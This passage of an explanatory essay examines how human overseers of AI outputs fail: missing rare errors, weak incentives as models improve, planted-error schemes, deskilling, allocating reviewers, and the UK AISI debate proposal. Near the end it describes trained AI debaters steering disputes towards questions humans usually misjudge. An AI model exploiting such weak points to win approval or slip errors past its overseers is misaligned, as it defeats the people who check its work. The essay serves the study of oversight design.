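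The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes failed attempts, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but also raised false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, extra rewards for finding rare targets helped somewhat, though rarity influenced people more than reward did. Selecting overseers may be more promising, since people differ in how well they find rare targets. A test for overseers should therefore include a long stretch at a realistic error rate.

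### Paying people to stay alert

Checking carefully takes effort, and an overseer who approves everything will usually be right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A company might then reasonably accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

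Suppose a careful check costs the overseer $1 worth of effort and catches 60 percent of errors, while a careless one catches none. The employer pays a bonus for every output that ends up correct. If the model is wrong with probability *p*, careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by 0.6*p*, so the bonus must be at least $1/(0.6*p*) to make the effort worthwhile. That is about $17 when the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, $167 at 1 percent and $1,667 at 0.1 percent. The employer pays this bonus on nearly every output, because most outputs were already correct before the check.

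Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that no pay formula based only on the accuracy of the final outputs solves this, because the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. If bonuses are proportional to the number of correct outputs, the cost grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. For other formulas, the proven minimum grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*.

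The proof doesn't cover paying overseers for each confirmed error they catch. At an error rate of 1 percent, a bounty of $167 per caught error would give the same incentive at an average cost of $1 per output. But a careful overseer would earn it only once in about 167 outputs, and somebody would have to rule on every objection.

Yin and colleagues instead propose planting errors, which they call sentinels, and paying overseers a bonus for correcting them. If 5 percent of outputs contain a planted error, a bonus of about $33 makes checking worthwhile however rare the model's own errors are, again for about $1 per output. This works only if overseers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Overseers must also either supply the right answer or lose money for false objections, so that they can't profit by rejecting everything.

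Planting errors also makes errors more common, which could in principle reduce the prevalence effect. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

### Do people lose the skill?

Overseers who work with AI every day may become worse at judging without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones,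 a drop of 6.0 points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study didn't assign doctors or periods at random, so something else may have changed over those months. It also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The patients differed too, but the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, and that should have raised detection slightly rather than lowered it. On the other hand, doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

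A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors showed no clear change either.

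The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help overseers, whose job is to keep working alongside it.

A theoretical model in *The Institutional Window* (2026) asks what share of cases people must work through themselves to keep their skill. In the model, people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong and lose skill on cases they leave to it. The required share is

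γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's error rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. If φ is ten times γ, people must work half of all cases when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 91 percent when it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because people presumably also learn something from checking correct answers. If they learn a fifth as much from a correct answer as from a wrong one, the required shares in the example become 26 and 32 percent. Keeping up the skill would still take a good part of these scarce overseers' time.

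### Testing again with each new model

Giving 100 current overseers two new tests of 50 outputs each takes only about 170 hours at a minute per output, or around 1 percent of a month's reviewing. If 30 of them no longer catch enough of the new model's errors, the company has to screen another 1,500 candidates to replace them, which takes 2,500 hours. Each new test also needs fresh errors. As the areas where people outdo models shrink, each round of testing may find fewer people worth hiring.

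### Where to use a scarce group

A company with few good overseers has to decide which outputs they see. Suppose 10,000 of the million outputs are wrong and every overseer has Y's original rates.

| Use | Outputs people judge | Errors caught | Correct answers disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing everything | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 231,000 |
| Auditing a 1 percent sample | 10,000 | 60 | 2,310 |
| Settling disagreements between two models | 7,900 | 2,400 | 920 |
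| Labelling outputs to check an AI judge | 2,000 | depends on the AI judge | depends on the AI judge |

**Reviewing everything** catches the most errors and is the only use of overseers that gives them a chance to catch every one. Errors still get through when overseers misjudge them or, as the months go by, stop looking for them. The 231,000 mistaken objections are a serious burden, because somebody has to settle them. In practice, people start to check less thoroughly long before they have this much to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write code. The developers settled for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, so errors the tests didn't cover could get through. All 17 used agents frequently and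 12 worked for the same company, so other workplaces may differ.

**Auditing a sample** provides an estimate of how often the model is wrong and in what ways, but directly corrects almost none of its errors. The estimate has to be adjusted for errors the overseers miss. If they confirm 60 errors in 10,000 outputs, the measured error rate is 0.6 percent, and dividing by their catch rate of 60 percent gives the true rate of 1 percent. The adjusted figure will still be too low if the catch rate comes from a test that lacked the misconceptions people share with the model. Audits also miss rare kinds of error. If a dangerous mistake occurs ten times in a million outputs, a 1 percent sample has only about a one in ten chance of including it.

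**Settling disagreements** uses people's time far better. The table assumes that a second model is also wrong 1 percent of the time, and that the two models' errors correlate at 0.6, as Sonnet's and Gemini's did in Shi and colleagues' study. The overseers then judge fewer than 1 percent of outputs and catch almost a quarter of all errors. But both models are wrong on about 6,000 outputs, and if they give the same wrong answer, no person sees it. That study used much harder questions, so the true overlap could be quite different. Adding a small random audit would help show how many errors the two models share.

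Another way to narrow the work is to send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to accept the AI's confident answers and leave uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases added almost no benefit. As with the routing rules described earlier, no one reviews the AI's confident errors, so this policy suits work where such errors are rare or do little harm.

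**Labelling outputs** would let overseers cover the most decisions. Three overseers could each review the same 2,000 outputs, at ten minutes per output, in a combined 1,000 hours. The company could then test an AI judge against their verdicts before letting it check all million outputs. If 1% of the outputs contained errors and the judge caught half of them, it would catch 5,000. But a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20 errors, too few to measure the judge's catch rate well. Adding suspicious-looking outputs would supply more errors, but mostly of the kinds somebody already suspects.

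Mistakes in the labels do more damage than mistakes in ordinary reviewing. If the overseers approve a popular misconception, an AI judge that rejects it will be scored as wrong, and engineers may adjust the judge until it accepts the misconception. The budget also has to cover both good labels and the incentives that keep labellers careful. Yin and colleagues worked out how to split a single budget between planted errors and the most informative items, and in their experiments this gave more accurate estimates than standard methods for the same money.

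### Designing around human error

Human errors limit all four uses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has proposed a way to design oversight that would tolerate some of these errors. The proposal concerns *debate*, in which one AI, Alice, tries to convince a judge that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute her. The debaters break the dispute into smaller questions, and people answer some of them.

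The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of the possible questions, though nobody knows which. Bob may then pick any set of up to that share of the questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If Alice can win whichever set he picks, her argument doesn't depend on the human answers in any one such set. It therefore holds even with the answers people really get wrong, since Bob could have picked exactly those questions.

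This would require only a limit on how often people are wrong, and their errors would not have to differ from a model's. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited abilities, and the institute is not sure how much of it applies to real ones.

A harder problem is deciding which questions ε refers to. Suppose people are wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters might steer a dispute towards unusual questions that nearly all fall within that 1 percent, so people could be wrong on most of what they are asked. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce would avoid this, but people's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how they would do on these.

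The safeguard may also reject many true statements. A reader of the proposal pointed out that if a statement depends on the answers to a few specific questions, those questions are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob can override all of those answers and Alice can't win.

It is also unclear how large ε should be. The institute suggests comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time, but this would also require scarce overseers and couldn't reveal misconceptions that both groups hold. It also suggests raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little. It concedes that this would set ε based on what is competitive rather than what is safe.
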